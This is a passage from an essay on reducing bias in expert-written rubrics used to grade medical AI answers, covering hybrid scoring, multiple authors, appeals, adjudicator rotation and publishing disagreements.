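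A hybrid pipeline can handle each claim in an answer differently. For the PSA answer, raters can apply the expert's reference to "a normal result means you don't have cancer" and give their own opinion on "men of your age should have one", with the two results in separate columns. Raters should converge in the first column, and any remaining disagreement is a reason to improve the rubric. The result in the second column is the spread of votes. A developer who needs a single rule for the second column can set one later and publish it as a policy, for instance that an answer should present the test as the patient's decision.

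### Reducing the lean

Hiring several rubric authors reduces the bias that comes from one author's personal habits. If scores vary between rubrics with a standard deviation of 8 points, as they did with the model-written rubrics for programming tasks, averaging three independent rubrics reduces it to about 5. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three authors share, so they should come from settings that differ in the ways that matter to the users. They should also review the same questions, because a doctor in Nairobi and a doctor in Boston who write rubrics for different questions won't notice each other's assumptions.

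When a project merges criteria from several rubric authors, keeping only those that most authors want discards what a single author knows about local law or disease. It is better to keep that author's criterion and attach a condition, such as "if the patient lives in India". *Beyond the Rubric* similarly recommends keeping a shared rubric and adding checks tied to a region and a date.

Linking criteria to guidelines, as Mutisya and colleagues propose, makes an expert's personal opinions easier to spot, but it replaces them with those of the guideline's editors. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a benchmark based on *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors, and acknowledges that this single editorial source may differ from other national guidelines. The benchmark includes 82 pairs of US and international editions, but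 both editions come from the same publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems.

Appeals let raters object to a criterion without being marked wrong. The form can include an option such as "I applied this criterion, but I think it's unfair", with space for a reason. If several raters object to the same criterion, an expert from outside the original group reviews it. Lay raters can readily notice when a criterion takes for granted that a patient can pay for a private scan, but they would struggle to dispute a dose, so appeals should mostly concern values. None of the studies discussed here tested such a system, and it can't help if raters who would have appealed have already been removed for failing gold questions.

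Rotating adjudicators makes their leanings measurable if the project assigns items to them at random. If two adjudicators each judge 300 disputed answers and reject about half, a difference of more than 8 percentage points between their rejection rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The project can then have both judge some of the same items to find out whether they differ over facts or values. Rotation spreads several people's leanings across the disputed items, but it doesn't affect the other labels, as the routes above show.

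Publishing disagreements takes the least work. A project can release its rubric with the experts' specialties and countries, the criteria they argued about, the reasons on each side, and the individual votes. It should also list what the experts chose to leave out, such as the red tape on guide canes in Johnson and colleagues' study, because nobody can infer that from the labels. A user who disagrees with an omission can then add the criterion and have raters check only that.
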